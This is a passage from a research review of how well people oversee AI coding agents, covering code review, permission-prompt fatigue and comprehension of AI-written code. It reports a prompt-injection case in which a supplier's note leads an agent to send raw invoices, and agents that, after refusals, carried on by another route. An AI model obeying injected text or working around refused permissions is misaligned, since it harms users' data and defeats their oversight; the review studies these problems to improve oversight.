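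Whether the reviews were independent depends on who counts as the author. Averaged across projects, 40 per cent of agent-written pull requests had only one human participant, the developer who had set the agent to work. If the agent counts as the author, her review is independent, and 66 per cent of agent-written pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48 per cent of human-written ones. If the agent counts as her tool, she was checking her own work, and the 66 per cent drops to 25. The distinction matters little for comprehension debt as long as she read the code, because then somebody understands it. It matters more for catching mistakes, because she may miss a wrong assumption in the code if it came from her own request.

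### Do reviewers get used to approving?

A project can review more of its agents' work while each review gets more superficial. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Habituation at the Gate* by following 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over these months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

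Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less after approving many changes without trouble. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but look just as closely. The weak point in this argument is that they judge how closely people looked by the number of comments. If the agents' code had improved, reviewers would have found fewer problems, and comments would have fallen even if people still read every line. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during 2025.

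They also found that the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes time the pull request spent waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers spent longer reading.

Agarwal and colleagues say their trend runs opposite to this one. Both findings could be right, since one is about how many pull requests get a review and the other is about what a regular reviewer does in each. They also cover mostly different months. The data on individual reviewers end in the summer of 2025, when public projects were only beginning to review most of what their agents wrote.

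### Extra scrutiny for AI-written code

Some evidence suggests that people read AI-written code more carefully than other code when they read it at all. At the company, pull requests with the AI label drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after an adjustment for size. They took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to a decision, and were no less likely to receive a human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code. But He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

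Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61 per cent of the 239 practitioners said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If they were still unsure after review, 44 per cent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one. Such surveys record what people believe they do, or would like to do, and the differences in practice may be modest. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with the same number of human-written ones, all from popular Python projects, and found that most differences in their content, review and merging were small.

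Extra scrutiny of this size is compatible with the decline at the company. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of its pull requests carried the AI label, and the total number of pull requests had tripled. Nine per cent more comments on each AI-labelled request could hardly make up for that increase.

Many agent-written pull requests that only an AI has reviewed never reach the main code, so a count of all pull requests without human review overstates how much unread code people go on to use. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked at agent-written pull requests on which reviewers had commented without formally approving them or asking for changes. People merged 45.2 per cent of the 281 on which only AI reviewers had commented, and 68.4 per cent of the 1,176 on which only people had. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the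 quality of the AI reviewers' comments. Few of the comments on the abandoned pull requests raised serious problems. But the researchers didn't examine the comments on the merged pull requests, so they can't show that poor comments made the difference. People may comment on the changes they already want.

### What a review record cannot show

A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The median pull request at the company had 61 lines, which would take less than four minutes to read at Thoughtworks' speed, and a reviewer who finds no problems often has no comment to make. People can also read code without the review record showing it. Sumner read a good deal of the Bun port while his agents were still writing it, and two colleagues may go through a change together on a call before one of them approves it.

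On the other hand, a reviewer may comment without reading the code. Duma and colleagues count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and even "thanks" as human review, because they couldn't reliably separate such remarks from real criticism. A reviewer can also ask an AI for comments and post them under her own name. Researchers filter out automated accounts and comments that follow a standard template, but they would probably count these as human-written.

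Approval speed is not much better evidence. In May 2025, the median agent-written pull request in the public projects was merged about 20 minutes after it was opened, which is long enough to read more than 300 lines at Thoughtworks' speed. An approval ten seconds after a thousand-line change appeared would be much stronger evidence that the reviewer hadn't read it, unless they had already seen the code elsewhere.

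At the company, reviewers commented on about 44 per cent of the pull requests they reviewed at the start, and about 31 per cent at the end. The pull requests had become larger, so reviewers should, if anything, have had more to say about each. The fall in comments and the doubled workload make it likely that they were reading less closely. Better code could also explain some of the fall, as could a change in commenting habits, such as leaving small complaints to the AI reviewer.

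An experiment can test reviewers more directly by giving them code with known mistakes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes one in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. Whether the developers were told that a person or an AI had written it made no clear difference, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A company could run a similar test by adding a few known mistakes to pull requests and removing them before release. It could then count how many its reviewers caught, even if those reviewers don't usually leave comments.

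## Do people read permission prompts?

Before the reviewer at the shop saw any code, the agent may have asked the programmer dozens of times for permission to edit a file or run a command. Researchers can test how people answer such prompts by slipping in requests that people should refuse, much as they test reviewers with faulty code. The results concern the damage an agent might do while it works and have little bearing on comprehension debt.

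In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as they came up. They write that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code.

### Tiredness and habit

Approval fatigue sets in when requests are frequent, similar and nearly always harmless, and when each gives too little information to judge it. Suppose the shop's agent makes 40 requests in an afternoon, mostly to edit a file or run the tests. The programmer approves the first 39 and nothing bad happens. The fortieth is to run a script meant to empty the test database, but a settings file points the script at the real one. The prompt shows only the script's name. To catch the mistake, she would have to open the script and the settings file, and she would have to check the other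 39 requests just as thoroughly, because she can't tell in advance which one matters.

People use "approval fatigue" both for tiredness and for a learned habit of saying yes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 practitioners. One interviewee said of reading each request and approving it by hand, "This really is exhausting." Another said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

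The tired user would probably read prompts better after a break. The user with a habit has learned from experience that yes is the right answer, and would presumably click it even when rested. Fewer prompts would help the tired user, but the user with a habit needs prompts that look different when something is wrong, or that are wrong often enough to be worth reading. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something", rather than out of tiredness or habit.

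### What the 93 per cent figure shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the best-known figure, that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic gave the figure when introducing auto mode as an alternative to clicking "approve", and Salerno and colleagues cite it as a sign of approval fatigue.

An approval rate of 93 per cent proves very little by itself about whether people read permission prompts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A careful user refuses those 10 and also 60 harmless ones, perhaps because she wants the agent to try something else, so she approves 93 per cent. Another user who pays no attention and approves 93 per cent at random has the same approval rate, but he lets through about 9 of the 10 harmful prompts.

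If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a user who refused only those would approve 99 per cent, so a very high approval rate can be a sign of good judgement. To tell this user from one who approves without reading, we need to know which requests were harmful, and Anthropic doesn't give that breakdown.

### Tests with requests that people should refuse

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people in the United States who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant. Everyone saw the same day of email, travel and errands, in which the assistant tried to take 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

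One group had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94 per cent of the required actions and 40 per cent of the unrequested ones, so they could tell the two apart, though not very well. For a second group, an AI model let 8 of the required actions through and prompted people about the other 10. This group approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions.

A third group first set their own rules for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could always act, must ask or must never act. Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, 148 (60 per cent) still went ahead. Users approved 133 of these when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule that allowed them.

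An unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, and 88 per cent of the first group approved it. Excluding that call lowers the first group's approval rate for unrequested actions from 40 to 32 per cent.

Some approvals are harder to explain away because they contradict the participants' own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle some of these actions. Later, the people who set rules received prompts for 56 unrequested actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

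Yan can't explain why the third group approved so much. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much they had let through.

Tiredness can't explain much of this either. The first group spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, about eight seconds each, and the whole session lasted around 11 minutes. But no real money or messages were at stake, so people may have been more careless than they would be with their own bank account.

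In a second experiment, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, 960 in all. Half the requests were harmful by design, because they broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

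Four groups of 20 volunteers each used a different version of the prompt. Those who saw an ordinary prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests and 92 per cent of the harmless ones. They answered only a dozen requests, half of them harmful, so they had little chance to get tired or to come to assume that every request was safe. Most of their mistakes probably came from a lack of information.

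If the volunteers answered 1,000 prompts at these rates, and 10 of the prompts were harmful, they would approve about 91 per cent overall, close to Anthropic's figure of 93 per cent, and let through 5 or 6 of the harmful ones. A real user who accepts 93 per cent could therefore be like these volunteers, somewhere between the careful user and the one who clicks at random. But this is a guess, because coding agents make different requests, and the volunteers saw harmful ones far more often than users normally do.

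### What people do at work

Outside experiments, researchers mostly have to rely on self-reports. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet in response to another question, about permissions in general, 70 per cent said they paid close attention.

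A smaller study found less careful reading. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before an experiment. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Sixteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, and these figures rely on what users reported, since nobody observed them at work.

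Skimming may be sensible if people slow down for the riskier requests. In the larger survey, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Someone who glances at a request to read a file but studies a request to delete one is sorting by risk, much as the middle view recommends for code. The careful user who approves 93 per cent of prompts might work this way. This approach fails when a dangerous request looks routine, like the script that empties the shop's database.

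Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. They counted the user's review as one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information (some reports involved both).

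Their example of an uninformative prompt comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command. Accepting that offer would have given the agent much wider permission than it needed to change one word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because approving a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py means approving everything in the script.

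We can't estimate from these reports how often people miss a harmful request, because users post about lost folders but rarely about prompts that helped them prevent a loss. Closer reading wouldn't have prevented all the damage, because some agents found another way to do what a safeguard had blocked. Similarly, after an interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

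Experienced users often avoid permission prompts by approving everything automatically. Anthropic published data on this for Claude Code in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions. An unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, puts the share at over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions or more.

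This looks like approval fatigue, but it could have other explanations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, describes a gradual build-up of trust. It also notes that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some users may only have been changing the settings to suit themselves. People who dislike working with agents are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

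Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki. They may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when it went wrong. That can be a reasonable way to supervise an agent if they are watching and can react before the damage is done. But a user may also interrupt because she has changed her mind about what she wants, rather than because she has spotted a danger.

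### Better prompts

The other three prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested gave people progressively more help. The second added the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but picked out the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the auditor's case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. People still had to notice for themselves that this broke the user's instructions.

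| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from the fourth prompt could be due to chance, because there were only 20 people on each version. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the third prompt and the same number with the fourth.

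Better prompts also take longer to read. At these median times, answering 1,000 prompts would take about four and a half hours with the first version and more than nine with the fourth. If only 10 of the requests were harmful, a user with the fourth version would stop about three more of them than a user with the first, but would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones. The estimate of three may be optimistic, since people who know that half the requests are bad will read more suspiciously than people who see one bad request in a hundred. The extra time and refusals are worthwhile if the harmful requests would delete a customer database, but not if they would only leave a few stray files behind, so it makes sense to keep the fullest prompts for actions that could do serious damage.

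A clearer prompt also requires more trust from users. If the statement of the combined effect is wrong, someone who relies on it may approve a harmful request with more confidence than before. Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the recorded events behind it so that users can check it, and they want a further study in which some statements are deliberately false.

### Standing rules

Users can also reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance. But a rule set to "ask" still produces a prompt, and people in Yan's experiment chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked both unrequested actions without interfering with anything the user needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

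They had some reason to hesitate, since a rule against all spending would have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride the user wanted. "Ask", the option between "allow" and "never", is less cautious than it looks because it only postpones the decision until the user sees a prompt, and by then she may well say yes.

The usual "Always Allow" button has the opposite problem, because it grants too much permission. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and grants lasting permission to avoid more prompts. That permission covers the whole search tool, so the agent can later search the user's entire home folder without asking.

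Their remedy is a program called ConLeash, which offers narrower choices when the agent makes a request, such as permission to search only that folder. If the agent goes further, the program asks again. The 16 participants tried both designs and chose a lasting permission in 46 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13 per cent with the ordinary button. Permissions already granted covered 42 per cent of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no new prompt.

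So people who are reluctant to accept a broad rule in advance may still accept a narrow one when they face a real case. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove this.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions, in which agents had gone beyond the user's earlier permission 291 times. Ordinary lasting permissions would have flagged none of these, and ConLeash flagged 278. The test favours ConLeash, because its makers used their own definition of a permission's limits to decide which actions went beyond it. Many of the 291 actions may also have been harmless, and flagging those would have brought back some of the prompts that wear people out.

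Some companies replace the human approver with an automated one, which doesn't get tired but makes mistakes of its own.

### Checking afterwards

If users can reverse an action, they don't have to predict its effects from a line of code. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. At the end of a session, YoloFS lists which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted. If the agent had emptied a folder, the user would see the deleted files in the list and could reject the change.

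In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents themselves noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had fewer requests to answer.

The user still has to read the list at the end, and could accept it as carelessly as any prompt. But she decides only once, and she can see what the agent did to her files instead of guessing what a command might do. Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password and sent it to a stranger, so YoloFS still prompts her before an agent opens sensitive files.

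## Do people understand the code AI wrote for them?

Even people who read an agent's code may not understand it. Researchers measure what people learn by having them make a program with AI help and then testing what they know about it. Most of these experiments last an hour or two and use small programs.

### Ways to measure understanding

A researcher could test how well the programmer at the shop understands her order history code with a quiz that asks what a function is for, or what would happen if she removed a line. Quizzes are quick to mark, but they cover only what the researcher thought to ask. He could also show her two pieces of code that do the same thing and ask which one is in her program. Her answer would suggest how closely she had looked at the code, but people can understand a design without remembering the exact code.

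Another method is to plant errors in the code and count how many she finds. This is closer to real work, though she might find an error just by noticing that a line has changed. The test also wouldn't show whether she would notice something missing from the start, such as a check on who is asking for the orders.

Finally, he could ask her to add a feature without AI. This comes closest to the situation in which comprehension debt causes trouble, when someone has to change code they don't understand. But her success would also depend on the quality of the code, since a tidy, working program is easier to extend whoever wrote it.

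These tests barely cover why the program is built as it is, which Naur thought essential to know. Researchers also usually give them within minutes of the work, when people remember far more than they will in a year.

### Finding planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig, compares how well the same people understood code they had written alone, code they had made with AI, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew some Java. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each person did one task alone and one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They told participants at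 first that the research was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code for a test.

Once the programs passed a set of checks, the experimenter planted four errors in each, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. For the third task, participants got a ready-made solution with five errors. They then had to find the errors without any other tools.

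| | Written alone | Made with AI chat | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Finds that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The modelled times, which adjust for differences between the tasks and in people's skill, put people who had used the chat about five sixths of the way from knowing the code like a stranger to knowing it like its author. Compared with their own code, they missed about one more error in every twelve and took nine seconds longer to find each one. The size of the time gap is uncertain, as the data are consistent with self-written code taking anywhere from 1 to 38 per cent less time.

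Memory seems to explain most of the gap. Of every 100 errors planted in their own code, people found roughly 52 by remembering the original and 36 in other ways, such as working out what was wrong. In the code they had made with AI, they found about 27 by remembering and 53 in other ways. Someone who remembers the correct line has no need to reason, so these figures don't show that people reasoned worse about their own code. They also don't show whether people understood their own programs better or only remembered them better, or how much of the advantage would remain after a few months. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that people who said they understood a program better also found its errors faster, and that forgetting contributes to comprehension debt too.

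Of the 33 participants whose ratings the researchers could use, 18 said they understood both programs equally well, 12 said they understood their own better and 3 said they understood the AI-made one better. In interviews, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, though some thought the difference was negligible for tasks this small.

Using the chat cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how people checked the AI-made program and how they checked their own, despite the ten minutes saved. Of the 35 people, 27 ran the tests on the AI-made program and 25 on their own, while 11 reread the task description for the AI-made program and 7 for their own. Ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done"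 and said it would be a problem for their future self.

The results may not carry over to larger programs, since each task needed only one method, a short block of code that does a single job. The AI was also a modest one, Qwen3-32B, an open model that the researchers ran themselves with reasoning turned off. In a trial, it failed the grades task on all ten first attempts when given only the description, so participants probably had to work on its code. With a better model, they would have less to correct and might learn less. But Oertel and colleagues suggest that a better model might write code closer to what people expect, which would be easier to understand.

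### Learning a new library

To understand a program, people also need to know the tools it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how well programmers learned Trio, a library that helps a Python program do several things at once. The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers, and none had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half could ask an AI assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

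According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is large for about half an hour's work. Tamkin works at Anthropic, so the result goes against his employer's commercial interest.

The AI group wasn't clearly faster (about 23 minutes compared with 25), partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned from their own mistakes. The median person in that group ran into three errors, some of which they could fix only by understanding how Trio works, while the median AI user ran into one. Five participants in the planted-errors experiment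 also said their earlier mistakes had taught them where to look.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
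| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. The twelve in the last three, who used the AI more actively, averaged 69 per cent, slightly better than the people who had no AI. So the whole loss seems to have come from those who let the AI do most of the thinking. The groups are tiny, though, and the 86 per cent comes from two people. People who pasted the AI's code scored about the same as those who typed it out by hand, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

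### What agents change

An agent puts code into the program for people, while a chat assistant leaves them to do it themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One was an agent that edited their files directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so students had to write most of the code themselves. Nobody worked without AI, because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In early versions of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, a quarter or more of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

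The students then answered surprise questions about their own code, mostly from memory. When picking out their own code from two versions that did the same thing, chatbot users were right 96 per cent of the time and agent users 59 per cent, not much better than guessing. Agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of their code was for (63 per cent compared with 86) and at recognising names from their code (70 compared with 79). But the two groups did about equally well, at 74 and 75 per cent, when asked how the website would change if someone changed a given line.

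This last result might somewhat reassure Antirez, who cares more about a program's ideas than its lines, though someone in control of the ideas should also be able to say what a main function is for. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the questions about altered lines may have been too easy.

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add another way of winning, colours for the symbols and a reset button. Everyone now used the limited chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, this was because two effects cancelled each other out. Agent users started with more complete programs, which raised their scores by an estimated 18 percentage points, but they understood those programs less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. The estimates are rough, with only 54 students. Still, they show why a team shouldn't judge how well it understands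 its code by how easily it can add the next feature, which may be easy just because the code is in good shape.

In most jobs, programmers change existing systems instead of building new ones. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had 15 graduate students add one feature to an unfamiliar sports app without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their scores on questions about the app fell from 52 to 48 per cent with Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

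Copilot may have harmed understanding even though scores did not fall. Everyone used it second, when they already knew the app, so their scores should have risen. Tiredness could also explain why they didn't. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

### How large is the loss?

Two other studies found no clear loss. Oertel and colleagues report that Alakmeh and colleagues saw no major difference in comprehension among 21 people working with and without AI. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students with access to ChatGPT did no worse on questions about programming concepts after one assignment, and did better after another. Studies this small can easily miss a loss as large as the one Oertel and colleagues measured. Small samples don't explain why the ChatGPT users did better after one of the assignments,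 but that difference was barely statistically significant.

Where researchers found a loss, it was moderate. Scores were lower by about 8 percentage points for planted errors, 15 to 17 on the Trio quiz, and about 17 on average across the four kinds of question that Balepur and colleagues asked. That last figure compares a lot of AI help with a little, so the gap between using an agent and using no AI might be larger. But people who had worked with AI still knew a good deal about the result, and in the one experiment that also tested them on unseen code, they understood their AI-made code much better than the unseen code.

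These people had all worked on the task themselves, usually on a program small enough to take in at once. They had read the requirements, written prompts and tried out the results. The colleague who approved the shop's order history had done none of that, so he was more like someone reading code for the first time. In the planted-errors experiment, people found only two thirds of the errors in such code, even though they had read a description of the task, knew that there were errors to find and spent about four minutes on a single method. A reviewer with a 500-line pull request has far more to read and doesn't know whether it contains any errors. Beginners may find it harder still. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners showed that they understood AI-generated code in only 52 of 160 attempts. Even when they understood what the code was supposed to do, they failed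 to understand the code itself more than half the time.

All these experiments concern code, but Kosmyna and colleagues studied writing in the brain-activity experiment behind the term "cognitive debt". As Oertel and colleagues summarise it, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had the weakest connections between brain regions while they worked and felt the least ownership of the result. They also stayed less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 of the original 54 participants took part in that last session. Brain activity during writing doesn't measure how well someone understands the finished essay, so the study doesn't show whether a lawyer understands a brief that AI drafted for her.

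### AI use or passive use?

The other programming experiments show much the same split between active and passive users as the Trio study. In the planted-errors experiment, people took longer to find errors if more of their finished program came straight from the chat, and also if they pasted more of the task description into their prompts. The effect was strongest among people who did both. Among the agent users, seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78 per cent on the questions about their code, compared with 62 per cent for six who let changes through automatically by typing their next prompt.

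Among the students using Copilot, those who understood the app better went back to look at the code about eleven times each after writing some of it, compared with about twice for the others. They also spent only 8 per cent of their time reading Copilot's answers, while the others spent 24 per cent. So reading what the AI says about the code doesn't seem to be a good substitute for looking at the code.

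But in all these comparisons, people chose how to work. A student who already understands web pages can ask better questions and review a file more easily. The agent users who accepted changes file by file had scored 71 per cent on a knowledge test beforehand, compared with 60 per cent for those who let changes through automatically. Active use may lead to understanding, or the reverse, or both.

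Wider research on AI and learning has the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. It also describes trials with 1,222 people in all, in which AI help improved people's work at the time but made their later work without it worse. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and the harm among people who asked for solutions instead of hints, which may explain why the results differ. But in both cases, people had again decided for themselves what to ask. Similarly, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute without it than people who hadn't asked, but those who asked may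 have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

The best evidence that passive use causes the loss of understanding is the comparison between the agent and the chatbot, because the students didn't choose their tool. Both groups used AI, but the students who had to write most of the code themselves understood it better. This suggests that handing over the writing reduces understanding, and that using AI doesn't in itself prevent it.

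Even the seven agent users who accepted changes one file at a time understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. This is some evidence that careful review can't make up for not writing the code, but seven students are too few to settle the matter, and clicking "Accept" on each file doesn't prove that they read it. Naur would probably have expected this result, since he thought programmers acquire the theory of a program by building it.

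People could also use an agent actively, by asking it to explain its code or by writing the difficult parts themselves, but few of these students did. Twenty-five of the 27 agent users pasted in the task's requirements at some point, and 20 accepted all the agent's changes with one click. Agent users knew they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent to the chatbot for future work. "I didn't have to think at all," one wrote. Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite believing this would be "detrimental in the long run".

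## Does unread code cost more later?

Skipping the review may do harm later, when somebody has to repair or extend the code. The planted-errors experiment gives a rough idea of how much harm, because it measured both the time AI saved and the time people lost afterwards.

### A break-even calculation

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, people took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with an AI chat, a saving of 610 seconds. Searching for errors later took them 30 seconds longer in the AI-made program than in their own. On time alone, someone could search the AI-made program about 20 times before the extra search time exceeded the time saved writing it.

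But people also missed more errors in the AI-made program, an average of 0.80 out of four compared with 0.46 out of four in their own, or 0.34 more per search. Suppose each missed error later causes *c* seconds of trouble. Then *n* searches add *n* × (30 + 0.34*c*) seconds, and the AI stops saving time when that total reaches 610.

| Later searches | Saving left, ignoring missed errors | Cost per missed error that cancels it |
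|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 460 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 310 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

A misspelt heading might take a minute to fix, so a programmer could miss a few of those and still save time. But one writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues claimed that a repair can take four hours when nobody understands the system. If so, the extra missed errors would take over 80 minutes to fix on average, and the programmer would have lost time by using the AI after a single search. An error that shows customers each other's orders could do much more damage.

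The figure of 0.34 is probably too high for ordinary work, since few programs this short contain four errors. With only one error to find, using AI would raise the chance of missing it by 8.5 percentage points. A missed error would then have to take up nearly two hours to cancel out the time AI saved after one search. People would also learn the code better with each search, so the gap should shrink. Oertel and colleagues call the debt on these tasks small and say that people repaid it promptly.

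Larger programs don't necessarily change the answer. If a program ten times as long took ten times as long to write and to search, the AI would save 6,100 seconds, each search would take 300 seconds longer, and about 20 searches would still use up the saving. The balance gets worse only if the loss of understanding grows faster than the program. That seems likely, because the parts of a program affect one another, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts (10 parts form 45 pairs, and 20 parts form 190). Three participants noticed little or no difference in their understanding of such small programs, but expected one in larger programs.

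The experiment may also understate the loss because people searched the code for errors soon after making it and each error was visible within a single method. But it may overstate the loss because they had to search without AI, which most programmers would use.

Not every team can count on the initial time saving, either. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, cites a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Experienced developers working on code they knew well took about 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR thinks newer tools probably do save time. But a team that judges its saving by feel may overestimate how much time it has gained to offset extra work later.

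### When another developer changes the code

The people in the planted-errors experiment returned to programs they had made themselves, but at work the next person to change a program is often somebody else. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this situation with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to change, the people who received it should have taken longer or produced worse code.

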